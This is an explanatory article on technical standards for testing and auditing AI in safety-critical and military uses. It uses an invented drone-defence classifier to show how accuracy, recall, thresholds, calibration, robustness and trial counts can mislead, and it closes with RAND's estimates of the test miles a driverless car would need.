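# Standards for testing, reporting and auditing AI systems in safety-critical and weapon uses

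## Technical standards, the bodies that write them and the vocabulary of testing

Engineers now build artificial intelligence (AI) into systems whose failures can kill people, such as aircraft equipment, road vehicles, medical devices and weapons. A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods and that a recognised body has agreed. Industries and governments use standards to settle how makers should test these systems, how they should report the results and what records they should keep in case of an accident. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The organisations that write standards are called standards bodies.

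The running example is an invented system that protects a military base against drones. Radar and cameras track each approaching object, an AI classifier labels it "hostile drone" or "not hostile", and a human operator must approve any engagement. If the classifier labels a hostile drone "not hostile", the drone gets through. If it labels a medical helicopter "hostile drone", an operator with a few seconds to decide may approve the shot.

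*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) defines a standard more exactly, as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted "for repeated or continuous application". A technical specification may cover a product's performance and safety levels, the methods for testing it, or the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements (conformity assessment).

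Several other kinds of document resemble standards but work differently. A law, passed by a legislature, binds everyone within its scope. A government directive binds the department that issues it, as Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons binds the US Department of Defense. A guidebook only advises. For example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has released successive issues of a concept paper on AI for comment, which show applicants how the regulator is thinking. A company policy, as ISO and IEC define it, is the "intentions and direction" of an organisation as formally expressed by its top management, which can change the policy at any time. These categories overlap a little, since standards bodies also publish advice. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), for instance, warns readers not to take its contents for regulatory requirements.

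### How a voluntary document gains force

The simplest way to make a standard binding is through a contract. A defence ministry buying an air-defence system can require in the purchase agreement that the maker measure the classifier's performance by a named standard. If the maker then skips a step of the method, it breaches the contract.

Procurement rules do the same thing on a larger scale. In the United States, the White House budget office, OMB (2016), revised Circular A-119, a policy under which federal agencies prefer standards from open, consensus-based bodies to specifications that the government writes for itself. The US Department of Defense's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; OMB Circular A-119* (1999) had already added an earlier version to the rules for federal buyers. An agency buying inspection drones would therefore look for a suitable existing standard before drafting its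 own. Agencies can still judge whether a standard suits their mission. They can also accept a supplier's own declaration of conformity instead of a certificate from an outside body, so two products bought to the same standard may have gone through very different checks.

A law can also cite a standard. In the US, a regulation can name a standard and make its text binding on the people the regulation covers, which regulators call incorporation by reference. Standards are copyrighted and often cost money, so US law requires an incorporated standard to be "reasonably available" to those it affects. An agency may stay with an older edition if the new one would add costs that the benefits do not justify. Europe cites harmonised standards, which are voluntary, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

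Voluntary standards can also matter in court, though their effect there is less predictable. Suppose a car with automatic braking hits a pedestrian at night, and the injured person sues the manufacturer for negligence. No law required the manufacturer to follow the industry's published test method, which includes runs in the dark. But the claimant's expert can present that method as evidence of what a careful manufacturer does, and the manufacturer then has to explain why it tested only by day. The court may give the standard a lot of weight or very little.

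### The bodies that matter

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO says was created in 2017. It also advises other ISO and IEC committees that work on applications of AI, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's national standards portal.

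Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the EU's AI Act, on subjects including risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards.

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that writes its own standards. It also has liaison status with SC 42, so it can comment on drafts and propose new work but cannot vote.

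The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government measurement laboratory. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance. A 1995 law gave NIST the job of coordinating how federal agencies check conformity to standards.

In aviation, the standards are written by SAE International, an engineering society based in the United States, and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data. The two bodies' joint committee is drafting a new standard, ARP6983/ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE reported in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) that a first ballot in spring 2025 drew about 1,800 comments and that they hoped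 to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

NATO sets standards so that allied forces can fight together. Member states negotiate standardisation agreements, known as STANAGs, on matters from ammunition to data formats. Each state then decides whether to ratify an agreement, sometimes with reservations, and those that ratify it put it into effect in their own forces.

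### How ISO and IEC draft a standard

Countries vote on ISO and IEC standards through national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain. A national body that commits to active work in a committee is called a P-member, for "participating". The people who write the text are mostly specialists nominated by the national bodies, but ISO expects them to act in the working group as independent experts and set national positions aside. Companies have no vote of their own. The current edition of the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) prescribes the following steps.

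| Stage | Who decides | Rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members | Two-thirds of those voting approve, and at least four or five members (depending on the committee's size) nominate experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Committee draft | P-members comment; the chair judges | Consensus | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
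| Final draft | All national bodies | Same as for the enquiry draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC central offices | Correction of errors only | Within 6 weeks |

Between the proposal and the committee draft, the working group produces one or more working drafts. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication.

Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whether opposition is sustained, and even sustained opposition is not a veto. The formal ballots are stricter. An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 30 P-members vote, 20 for and 10 against, the draft meets the first condition but fails the second,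 because a third of the votes are negative. If 12 other countries with no active role in the committee also vote in favour, the negative share drops to 10 in 42, just under a quarter, and the same draft passes. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, unless it gets an extension, which can be granted once for up to a year. Committees that cannot agree in time, or whose subject is still developing, may publish a Technical Specification instead, which can contain requirements but needs only a two-thirds vote of P-members. A Technical Report needs a simple majority and cannot contain requirements. The letters TS or TR before a document's number therefore show whether it can contain requirements.

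The document most relevant to the air-defence classifier shows how long standardisation can take. SC 42 agreed in October 2019 to ballot a proposal on measuring how well machine-learning systems classify, and ISO/IEC published the result in 2022 as a Technical Specification, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213). Its replacement, a full International Standard, became a registered enquiry draft only on 29 May 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC (2026) at Serbia's national standards body.

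### Management, test methods and pass marks

TS 4213 is a test-method standard. It specifies how to measure a classifier's performance, so that two laboratories testing the same classifier can compare their results. The draft that will replace it has a wider scope, which ISO/IEC also describe as methodologies for measuring performance. A ministry that wants the classifier to catch at least 95 of every 100 hostile drones still has to set that threshold elsewhere, usually in the contract.

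Some product standards set a numerical pass mark. The European standard for industrial safety helmets, EN 397, limits the force that may reach the wearer's head when a weight falls on the helmet from a set height. Standards of this kind are hard to write for AI, partly because the right number depends heavily on the use. Judging by their titles, none of the main SC 42 documents on the Luxembourg list sets a minimum performance level for a particular product.

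Management standards require an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, review its own results and correct what goes wrong. The aviation draft, which fits none of these descriptions neatly, sets objectives for how developers build a machine-learning component. The objectives grow stricter with the integrity level, which depends on how severe a failure would be.

The leading management standard for AI is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 42001. An outside body can audit a company against it and issue a certificate. The certificate covers the company's management system, though buyers may well mistake it for a statement about the product. The company decides which of its activities the system covers, sets its own AI objectives and criteria for acceptable risk, and may leave out controls from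 the standard's reference list if it documents a justification.

The maker of the air-defence classifier could hold such a certificate and set an objective of 80 percent recall, which is the share of real hostile drones that the system detects. If the test team measures 81 percent, files the result and reports it to a management review, the review can record that the product met its objective. Every step may conform to the standard even though the classifier misses about one hostile drone in five.

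A company that never measured its classifier, or that ignored repeated failures, should have trouble keeping the certificate, because the ISO/IEC standard requires monitoring, corrective action and a documented assessment of the system's effects on people. An auditor can ask for the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, but the standard provides no figure to compare it with.

The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires of providers, and it requested a new standard. JTC 21 published that standard, EN 18286, in 2026. CEN and CENELEC also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. This can confuse buyers, because adoption alone brings no legal presumption of conformity with the Act.

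### Verification, validation, test and evaluation, audit

Verification checks a system against its specification. Suppose the classifier's specification requires a label within two seconds and 95 percent recall on a fixed library of radar and camera recordings. Engineers run the recordings through the system, time the labels and calculate the recall. If both results meet the requirements, the system has passed verification on those two points, though it may still have other faults.

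Validation checks that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A drone classifier can meet its specification and still fail validation. For example, the specification might not cover farm drones, although a farmer next to the base flies a crop-spraying drone every evening. If the classifier labels the sprayer hostile each time, the operators get used to dismissing its alarms and cannot rely on it.

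Test and evaluation, a term from military procurement, covers two distinct activities. Testing means gathering data. For example, a team might fly 200 drone sorties against a drone-detection system and record that it detected 190. Evaluation means judging whether that result makes the system fit for use. It might satisfy a commander who has guns as a second line of defence but alarm one who has no other defence. Verification and validation both draw on test data, so one flight programme can serve both if it is planned with both in mind.

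An audit is a systematic, independent and documented examination of evidence against stated criteria. The auditor does not have to conduct any flights. If the contract obliges the maker to report every sortie, the auditor compares the report with the range's flight records and might find that the range recorded 212 sorties but the report lists only 200. The missing twelve may have been left out for an innocent reason, such as a broken radar, or because they had the worst results. The auditor can find out which only if the records exist, which is one reason SC 42 is drafting a separate standard, ISO/IEC 24970, on what AI systems should log. ISO and IEC distinguish external audits, by a customer or an outside body, from internal audits, which an organisation conducts or commissions on itself, so an "independent" auditor can be a colleague from another department.

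Machine learning changes the balance among these activities. With conventional aviation software, reviewers can trace each piece of source code back to the requirement it serves, so much of verification consists of reading. SAE International and EUROCAE point out that this fails for a trained model because the machine produces the low-level design, people cannot directly understand it, and its parts do not correspond to functional needs. Their draft responds partly by limiting its scope to models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to the middle of aviation's five integrity levels. For the models it does cover, the committee treats safety as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under that approach, the case for trusting the air-defence classifier would rest largely on measured error rates and on who decided how many errors were acceptable.

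## Performance metrics: what they measure and what they miss

A performance metric is a number, calculated from test or operating data, that measures how well a system does a task. Nearly all the common metrics for a yes-or-no classifier come from counts of four outcomes. If an object is a hostile drone, the air-defence classifier either labels it hostile (a true positive, or hit) or fails to (a false negative, or miss). If the object is anything else, such as a gull or a crop sprayer, the classifier either labels it hostile (a false positive, or false alarm) or does not (a true negative).

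The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), which adopts ISO/IEC TS 4213 unchanged, gives the usual formulas, where TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | Share of all objects with the correct label |
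| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of hostile drones that the classifier detects |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are correct |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless objects that set off an alarm |

### A month at the base

Suppose a radar tracks 10,020 objects in a month, 20 of which are hostile drones. Its classifier has a recall of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

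| | 20 hostile drones | 10,000 other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Label "hostile drone" | 19 hits | 100 false alarms |
| Label "not hostile" | 1 miss | 9,900 correct |

The operators see 119 alarms, of which 19 are real, so precision is 16 percent. The system labels 9,919 of 10,020 objects correctly, so accuracy is 99.0 percent. But a broken system that never raises an alarm would miss every drone and still score 99.8 percent on accuracy, because it labels all 10,000 harmless objects correctly.

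Accuracy is a poor metric here because harmless objects outnumber drones by 500 to 1. TS 4213 advises against using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced. It also suggests comparing scores with trivial baselines, such as a classifier that always picks the most common class. These are recommendations ("should") in ISO's drafting language, not requirements ("shall"), so a maker who advertises 99.0 percent accuracy has not breached the document.

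Precision can also mislead because it depends on the mix of objects in the test. Suppose the maker tests the same classifier on 1,000 hostile drones and 1,000 other objects. It gets 950 hits and 10 false alarms, so the maker can truthfully advertise a precision of 99 percent. At the base, precision is 16 percent only because hostile drones are rare there. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix. A buyer who knows both, and roughly what the local air traffic consists of, can estimate the precision to expect.

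All these figures cover only objects that the radar tracked. If five more hostile drones flew in below the radar's view, the classifier's recall would still be 95 percent, but the base would have detected only 19 of 25 drones, or 76 percent. CEN's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (draft European standard prEN 18281) separates component evaluation from system evaluation for this sort of reason.

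The counts also depend on someone knowing the right answer. "Hostile" describes an intention, and the only difference between two quadcopters may be what their pilots intend. On a test range, the team knows which pilot is playing the attacker. For recordings of real operations, people have to judge each case afterwards and may disagree. TS 4213 suggests measuring their agreement, for example with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

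A classifier can also score well for the wrong reason. TS 4213 gives the example of a picture set where all the cats are in high resolution and all the dogs in low resolution, so a classifier may learn to distinguish the resolutions rather than the animals. Similarly, if the maker filmed every hostile drone at one desert range and every bird somewhere green, the classifier may have learned to recognise desert. It will still score well on every metric as long as the test recordings come from the same two places.

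### Choosing the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. The system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more drones but sets off more false alarms.

An annex to TS 4213 works through an invented classifier at five thresholds. This classifier is much weaker than the one at the base, but its rates show the trade-off clearly. The last two columns apply those rates to the same month of 20 drones and 10,000 other objects. The numbers of misses are averages.

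| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18% | 0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 68% | 2% | 6.4 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 3% | 5 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 14% | 0.8 | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 59% | 0 | 5,900 |

Lowering the detection threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 prevents 4.2 misses and adds 1,100 false alarms, or about 262 for each extra drone caught. This is worthwhile only if one miss does more harm than 262 false alarms. Lowering the threshold further, from 0.3 to 0.01, adds 5,625 false alarms for each extra drone caught.

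The commander cannot determine from any test whether 262 false alarms are acceptable, because that depends on what a drone would hit, which could be a full barracks or an empty fuel store, and on what else is in the sky. False alarms also differ in their consequences. One about a gull takes up a few seconds of an operator's time, but one about a medical helicopter may get the crew killed. False alarms can also cause later misses, once operators get used to dismissing them. The classifier's own metrics don't capture this effect, so weapon testers also need to measure how the operator and machine perform together.

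Civil uses differ just as much in which errors matter most. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) contrast a video filter for children with a system that spots shoplifters. The filter should favour precision in the videos it lets through, because blocking a harmless video matters less than showing a harmful one. A shop may prefer recall and accept some false alerts so that it misses fewer shoplifters.

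Some metrics build the trade-off into a single number. The F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), combines precision and recall with equal weight, and for the month at the base it comes to 27 percent. The general version, Fβ, gives a miss β² times the weight of a false alarm:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

With β set to 2, a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, and the score at the base rises to 48 percent. Anyone who thinks a miss is as bad as 262 false alarms would need a β of about 16. Most people who report an F2 score have probably not considered how many false alarms they think are as bad as one miss.

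Another common summary is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. TS 4213 describes it as poorly suited to unbalanced data and recommends a curve of precision against recall instead. The area under either curve also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. The base will use one threshold, so only the misses and false alarms at that threshold matter.

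### Calibration

Operators may see a confidence figure next to the label, such as "hostile drone, 90 percent". Calibration is how closely these figures match the share of labels that are correct. If the system labels 100 objects with 80 percent confidence and 80 of the labels are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. CEN defines it in the prEN 18281 draft by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose 60 labels carry 90 percent confidence and 45 of them are right (75 percent), while 40 labels carry 60 percent confidence and 24 are right (60 percent). The gaps are 15 points and 0 points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

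Weighting by size can hide poor calibration on the alarms at the base. Suppose all 119 alarms are displayed with 90 percent confidence. Only 16 percent are real, so the gap is 74 points. But alarms make up just 1.2 percent of all labels. If the other 9,901 labels carry almost full confidence and nearly all of them are right, the expected calibration error for the month is about 0.9 points, which looks excellent. The operator acts only on the alarms, and measuring their calibration separately would reveal the 74-point gap.

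### Robustness to changed or hostile inputs

ISO's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", which no real system can do. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the word means little until someone states which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. A usable requirement for the base would be that recall in fog with visibility as low as 500 metres stays within five percentage points of recall in clear air.

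The ISO text, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is a draft on statistical methods for neural networks. It separates unusual conditions within the intended domain of use from conditions outside it. At a coastal base, for example, fog is within the domain and a sandstorm is probably outside it. Testers have to try disturbances separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations, since fog and a scratched lens may each lower recall by a few points but together lower it by forty. The draft also recommends checking the network again when engineers move it to different hardware, because a chip that rounds numbers more coarsely can change the results.

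One method in the draft measures how far performance drops under a disturbance and passes the system if the drop is below a preset limit. This can fail the better system and pass the worse one. Suppose the limit is five percentage points. Drone classifier A's recall falls from 95 percent in clear air to 85 percent in fog, so it fails. Classifier B's recall falls from 60 to 58 percent, so it passes, although it misses almost three times as many drones in fog. Assessors therefore need to set a minimum performance level as well as a limit on the drop.

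Testing a system against hostile inputs is harder than testing it against bad weather. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that the network gives the wrong answer. Recall averaged over random noise is a poor measure of resistance to such inputs, because an attacker looks for one change that works and then uses it every time. The second part of the series, ISO's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which can sometimes prove mathematically that no change within a stated range will alter the label. They may also produce a counterexample or end without an answer. A proof holds only for its stated range, such as small changes in the brightness of each pixel, so it would not cover an enemy gluing cardboard wings to a drone.

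### Averages that hide the dangerous condition

Suppose the test team flies 1,000 hostile drones at the system and it detects 950, which gives the advertised 95 percent recall. It detects 891 of the 900 flown by day (99 percent) but only 59 of the 100 flown at night (59 percent). The average is high because the team flew mostly by day. An enemy who finds this out will attack at night, and recall will then be 59 percent, even though neither the system nor its test report has changed.

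The same thing can happen with false alarms. Suppose 10 of the month's 10,000 harmless objects were medical helicopters, and the classifier labelled six of them hostile. The other 94 false alarms were birds and farm drones. The overall false-alarm rate is 1 percent, but the rate for helicopters is 60 percent, and those are the false alarms that can kill someone. Ten helicopters are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but six errors in ten are reason enough not to rely on the 1 percent figure.

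Averages hide such cases because they weight each condition by how often it appeared in the test. The danger may be concentrated in a rare condition, as with the helicopter, or in whichever condition an opponent picks. Test reports therefore have to give separate results for each condition that matters. Someone has to name those conditions before the test, partly because a maker who chooses them afterwards can usually divide the data in a way that makes the system look good.

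The draft 24029-3 partly does this by requiring assessors to evaluate robustness in each part of the domain against a threshold for that part, and to justify how they divided the domain. Biometrics, the recognition of people by face or fingerprint, already has a published standard on how performance varies across demographic groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, which is listed in the AI Standards Hub's catalogue.

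### Response time

A correct label is useless if it arrives after the drone has hit. TS 4213 defines classification latency as the average time between a sample entering the processing pipeline and the model producing its answer. This average, too, can hide serious failures. If 99 labels take half a second each and one takes 30 seconds, the mean is 0.8 seconds, well within the two seconds in the classifier's specification. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 600 metres in those 30 seconds.

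A safety requirement should therefore limit the slowest cases, such as by requiring 999 labels in 1,000 within two seconds, and count any later label as a miss. It should also state the load, because a classifier may be quick with three objects in the air and slow with fifty, and fifty drones at once is the attack the base's defenders most fear. TS 4213 notes that queues form in processing pipelines and that batching inputs raises throughput but adds delay. Even a well-drafted latency figure leaves out the time the radar needs to form a track and the time the operator needs to decide.

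### Where the standards stand

Portail Qualité's July 2026 list and the records of the standards bodies give this picture of the documents on performance.

| Document | Subject | Published | In progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring classifiers | Technical Specification, 2022 | Enquiry draft of a full standard |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | First edition, June 2023 | Enquiry draft of a second edition |
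| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Overview of robustness methods | Technical Report, 2021 | – |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for robustness | International Standard, 2023 | – |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for robustness | – | Enquiry draft; voting closed by 28 April 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | – | Enquiry draft, March 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy; robustness | – | Projects with no draft text listed |

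The replacement for TS 4213, ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, appears from its title to extend the method to regression (predicting a quantity), clustering and recommendation.

ISO/IEC 25059 is more general. It names the qualities an AI system can have and arranges them in a hierarchy, with robustness, for example, as a part of reliability. ISO says buyers can use the list to check whether their stated requirements are complete. A ministry that does so might notice that its contract specifies recall but omits robustness. The standard extends an older quality model for ordinary software. Its committee had to revise the entry on functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", according to a passage quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*. Error rates therefore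 have to be measured. The measures are in a companion document, TS 25058, which ISO is also revising.

The computer vision draft, prEN 18281, is the most detailed of the European texts. It takes accuracy, precision, recall and F1 from ISO/IEC 4213 and adds measures for image analysis. A system that draws a box around a drone in an image scores a hit only if its box overlaps the true one enough, typically when the shared area is at least half the total area covered by the two boxes. A stricter overlap rule lowers recall even if the system is unchanged, so recall figures are comparable only if they use the same rule.

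The draft also requires users with unbalanced data to apply a remedy, and the permitted remedies include macro-averaging, balanced accuracy and "weighted variants". Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the classifier gets right, averaged across the classes. The classifier at the base scores 97 percent on it and the silent system scores 50 percent, which is a sensible result. Macro-averaging calculates a metric for each class and takes the unweighted mean. On macro-averaged F1, the classifier scores 63 percent and the silent system 50 percent.

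The draft's phrase "weighted variants" seems to cover weighted-average F1, which in TS 4213 multiplies each class's score by the size of the class. This favours the majority class, so the silent system again scores higher than the classifier, at 99.7 percent against 99.3. If the draft does cover this metric, a maker could satisfy the rule on imbalance by reporting it, which is the kind of problem the enquiry stage is meant to catch.

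CEN states that the metrics in the draft "provide point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and do not by themselves guarantee stable performance elsewhere. For robustness, it refers readers to prEN 18229-2, a number once assigned to a planned part on accuracy and robustness but now assigned to one on transparency. Accuracy and robustness have moved to two new parts. DIN, the German standards body, opened projects for both on 4 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* records the one for accuracy. The timetable of these drafts matters greatly for the EU's AI Act.

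### Methods without a pass mark

Like TS 4213, the newer drafts set no pass mark. The draft 24029-3 leaves the thresholds to the organisation doing the assessment. The computer vision draft is to include typical ranges for its metrics, but for information only.

Tamponi and colleagues criticise both the AI Act and the standards for not specifying metrics or acceptability thresholds. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and leaves the detail to standards, but the standards published or planned when they wrote were mostly too general to supply it. Providers therefore have to interpret the requirement themselves, and the result may be arbitrary.

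The right performance threshold depends on how the system is used. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, acknowledges that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It calls for standards to include general requirements that providers show their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate.

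This is a correct argument against a universal number. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent gives the base 100 false alarms a month, but it gives 2,000 at a site beside a seabird colony, with 200,000 harmless tracks. The reply does not rule out pass marks for narrow uses, where the conditions and harms are similar from one buyer to the next. Tamponi and colleagues propose layers of this kind, with general standards for shared principles, domain-specific standards for the risks of each field, and a repository of tests and benchmarks that providers can add to.

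Although the right threshold depends on the use, the provider should not be free to choose it. The draft 24029-3 requires organisations to determine their thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing, which at least stops a maker from testing first and then declaring the result sufficient. But if nobody has set a threshold when the project starts, the draft lets the organisation set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation", so a maker whose prototype reaches 80 percent recall can use 80 percent as the baseline for its threshold.

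A better rule would start from the harm the buyer can accept. Suppose the base expects 240 attacks a year and the commander will accept one drone a year getting through. Behind the classifier are guns that soldiers aim by eye, and these stop nine out of ten of the drones it misses. The classifier can then miss ten drones a year, so it needs a recall of about 96 percent. Without the guns it can miss only one, and the required recall rises to 99.6 percent. If the operators can look into 150 false alarms a month, the false-alarm rate must stay below 1.5 percent. The example classifier meets the limit on false alarms but narrowly fails on recall, even with the guns. If the fog that blinds the camera also blinds the gunners, the guns will stop fewer of the missed drones and the classifier will need a higher recall. A standard could require every buyer to do this calculation with their own inputs.

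## How much test evidence a safety claim needs

After setting a maximum failure rate, a buyer still has to decide how many trials would show that a system meets it. Suppose an automatic braking system stops for all 300 dummy pedestrians in a track test. Its measured failure rate is zero, but this is weak evidence that it never fails. A system that fails to stop for one pedestrian in a thousand would still stop for all 300 about 74 percent of the time.

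### What a clean test supports

Let p be the probability that the system fails a single trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

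For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

So 300 clean trials support, at most, the claim "below about 1 percent". A maker who wants to claim "below 1 in 100,000" needs about 300,000 clean trials, which would take nearly six years at one trial every ten minutes, day and night. The air-defence base without guns, which needed 99.6 percent recall, would have to test its classifier on 748 hostile drones without a miss.

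A test with 95 percent confidence will wrongly support a safety claim at most 5 percent of the time when the claim is false. For example, a braking system that fails on average once in 100 trials has a 4.9 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its maker can repeat the 300-trial test ten times and report only the best result, the chance of having a failure-free result to report rises to about 40 percent. Makers therefore need to set the number of trials in advance and report the results of every test.

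Requiring a perfect score can also fail good systems. A system that fails once in 200 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need to fail no more than about once in 2,850 trials. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. If the test plan allows one failure from the start, the maker needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same 1 percent claim.

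### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they match the conditions of real use, and that the system does not change. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI systems.

Suppose the testers ran their 300 braking trials over ten days, 30 a day. If each day's light determines whether the camera can see the dummy, all 30 trials that day will have the same result. The test then has ten independent results rather than 300, and the upper bound is 26 percent. Replaying recordings has the same weakness. If a network always gives the same answer to the same input, running it again on the same recording adds no information, so 30,000 runs on 300 recordings are still 300 trials.

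An adversary undermines the assumption about real use. People who attack a military base may well study its defences, whereas ordinary pedestrians do not study a car's test report. Testers then have no fixed mix of conditions to sample from. They can instead set a limit for each condition separately, but supporting a 1 percent limit in each of 20 combinations of weather, light and drone type would take 6,000 clean flights, and the attacker may still find a combination that was not tested.

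Updates are the most common problem. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a Technical Report on functional safety known as TR 5469, warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. A maker who retrains the braking system every month and has time for 300 trials between updates cannot support a claim below 1 percent from those trials alone, even after ten years. Combining results across versions requires a separate argument that no update made the system worse. Rerunning the old trials on each new version often catches new faults, but the trials are no longer a fresh sample if engineers also used them to tune that version.

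### The miles a driverless car would need

Fatal road accidents are so rare that driverless cars would have to travel very long distances to show that they are safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated these distances in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research institute RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the failure-free formula, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance.

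Since no fleet will be perfect, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when some failures occur. The years in this table are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, and every row uses 95 percent confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
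| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last row lists the miles needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if the cars are 20 percent safer. With only 5 billion miles, the chance of detecting a lower death rate falls to 50 percent.

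The distance also depends on how much safer the cars are. It rises to 215 billion miles for a 5 percent improvement in the death rate. About 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate is safer than human drivers, even with two deaths in that distance. Google's test fleet drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Driverless taxi services have since driven far more, which makes statistical comparisons of crashes and injuries much more practical than they were in 2016.

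The number of test miles needed also depends on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million. The shorter test would be weaker, because a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would pass it half the time.

Kalra and Paddock consider their own figures optimistic, partly because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and drivers leave many injuries and crashes unreported. Martyn Thomas, an engineer on a system safety mailing list, pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016) that the comparison holds only if the driverless cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A fleet that doesn't drive in snow,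 for example, has an easier task. The fleet's software is also unlikely to stay the same over 12.5 years of driving.

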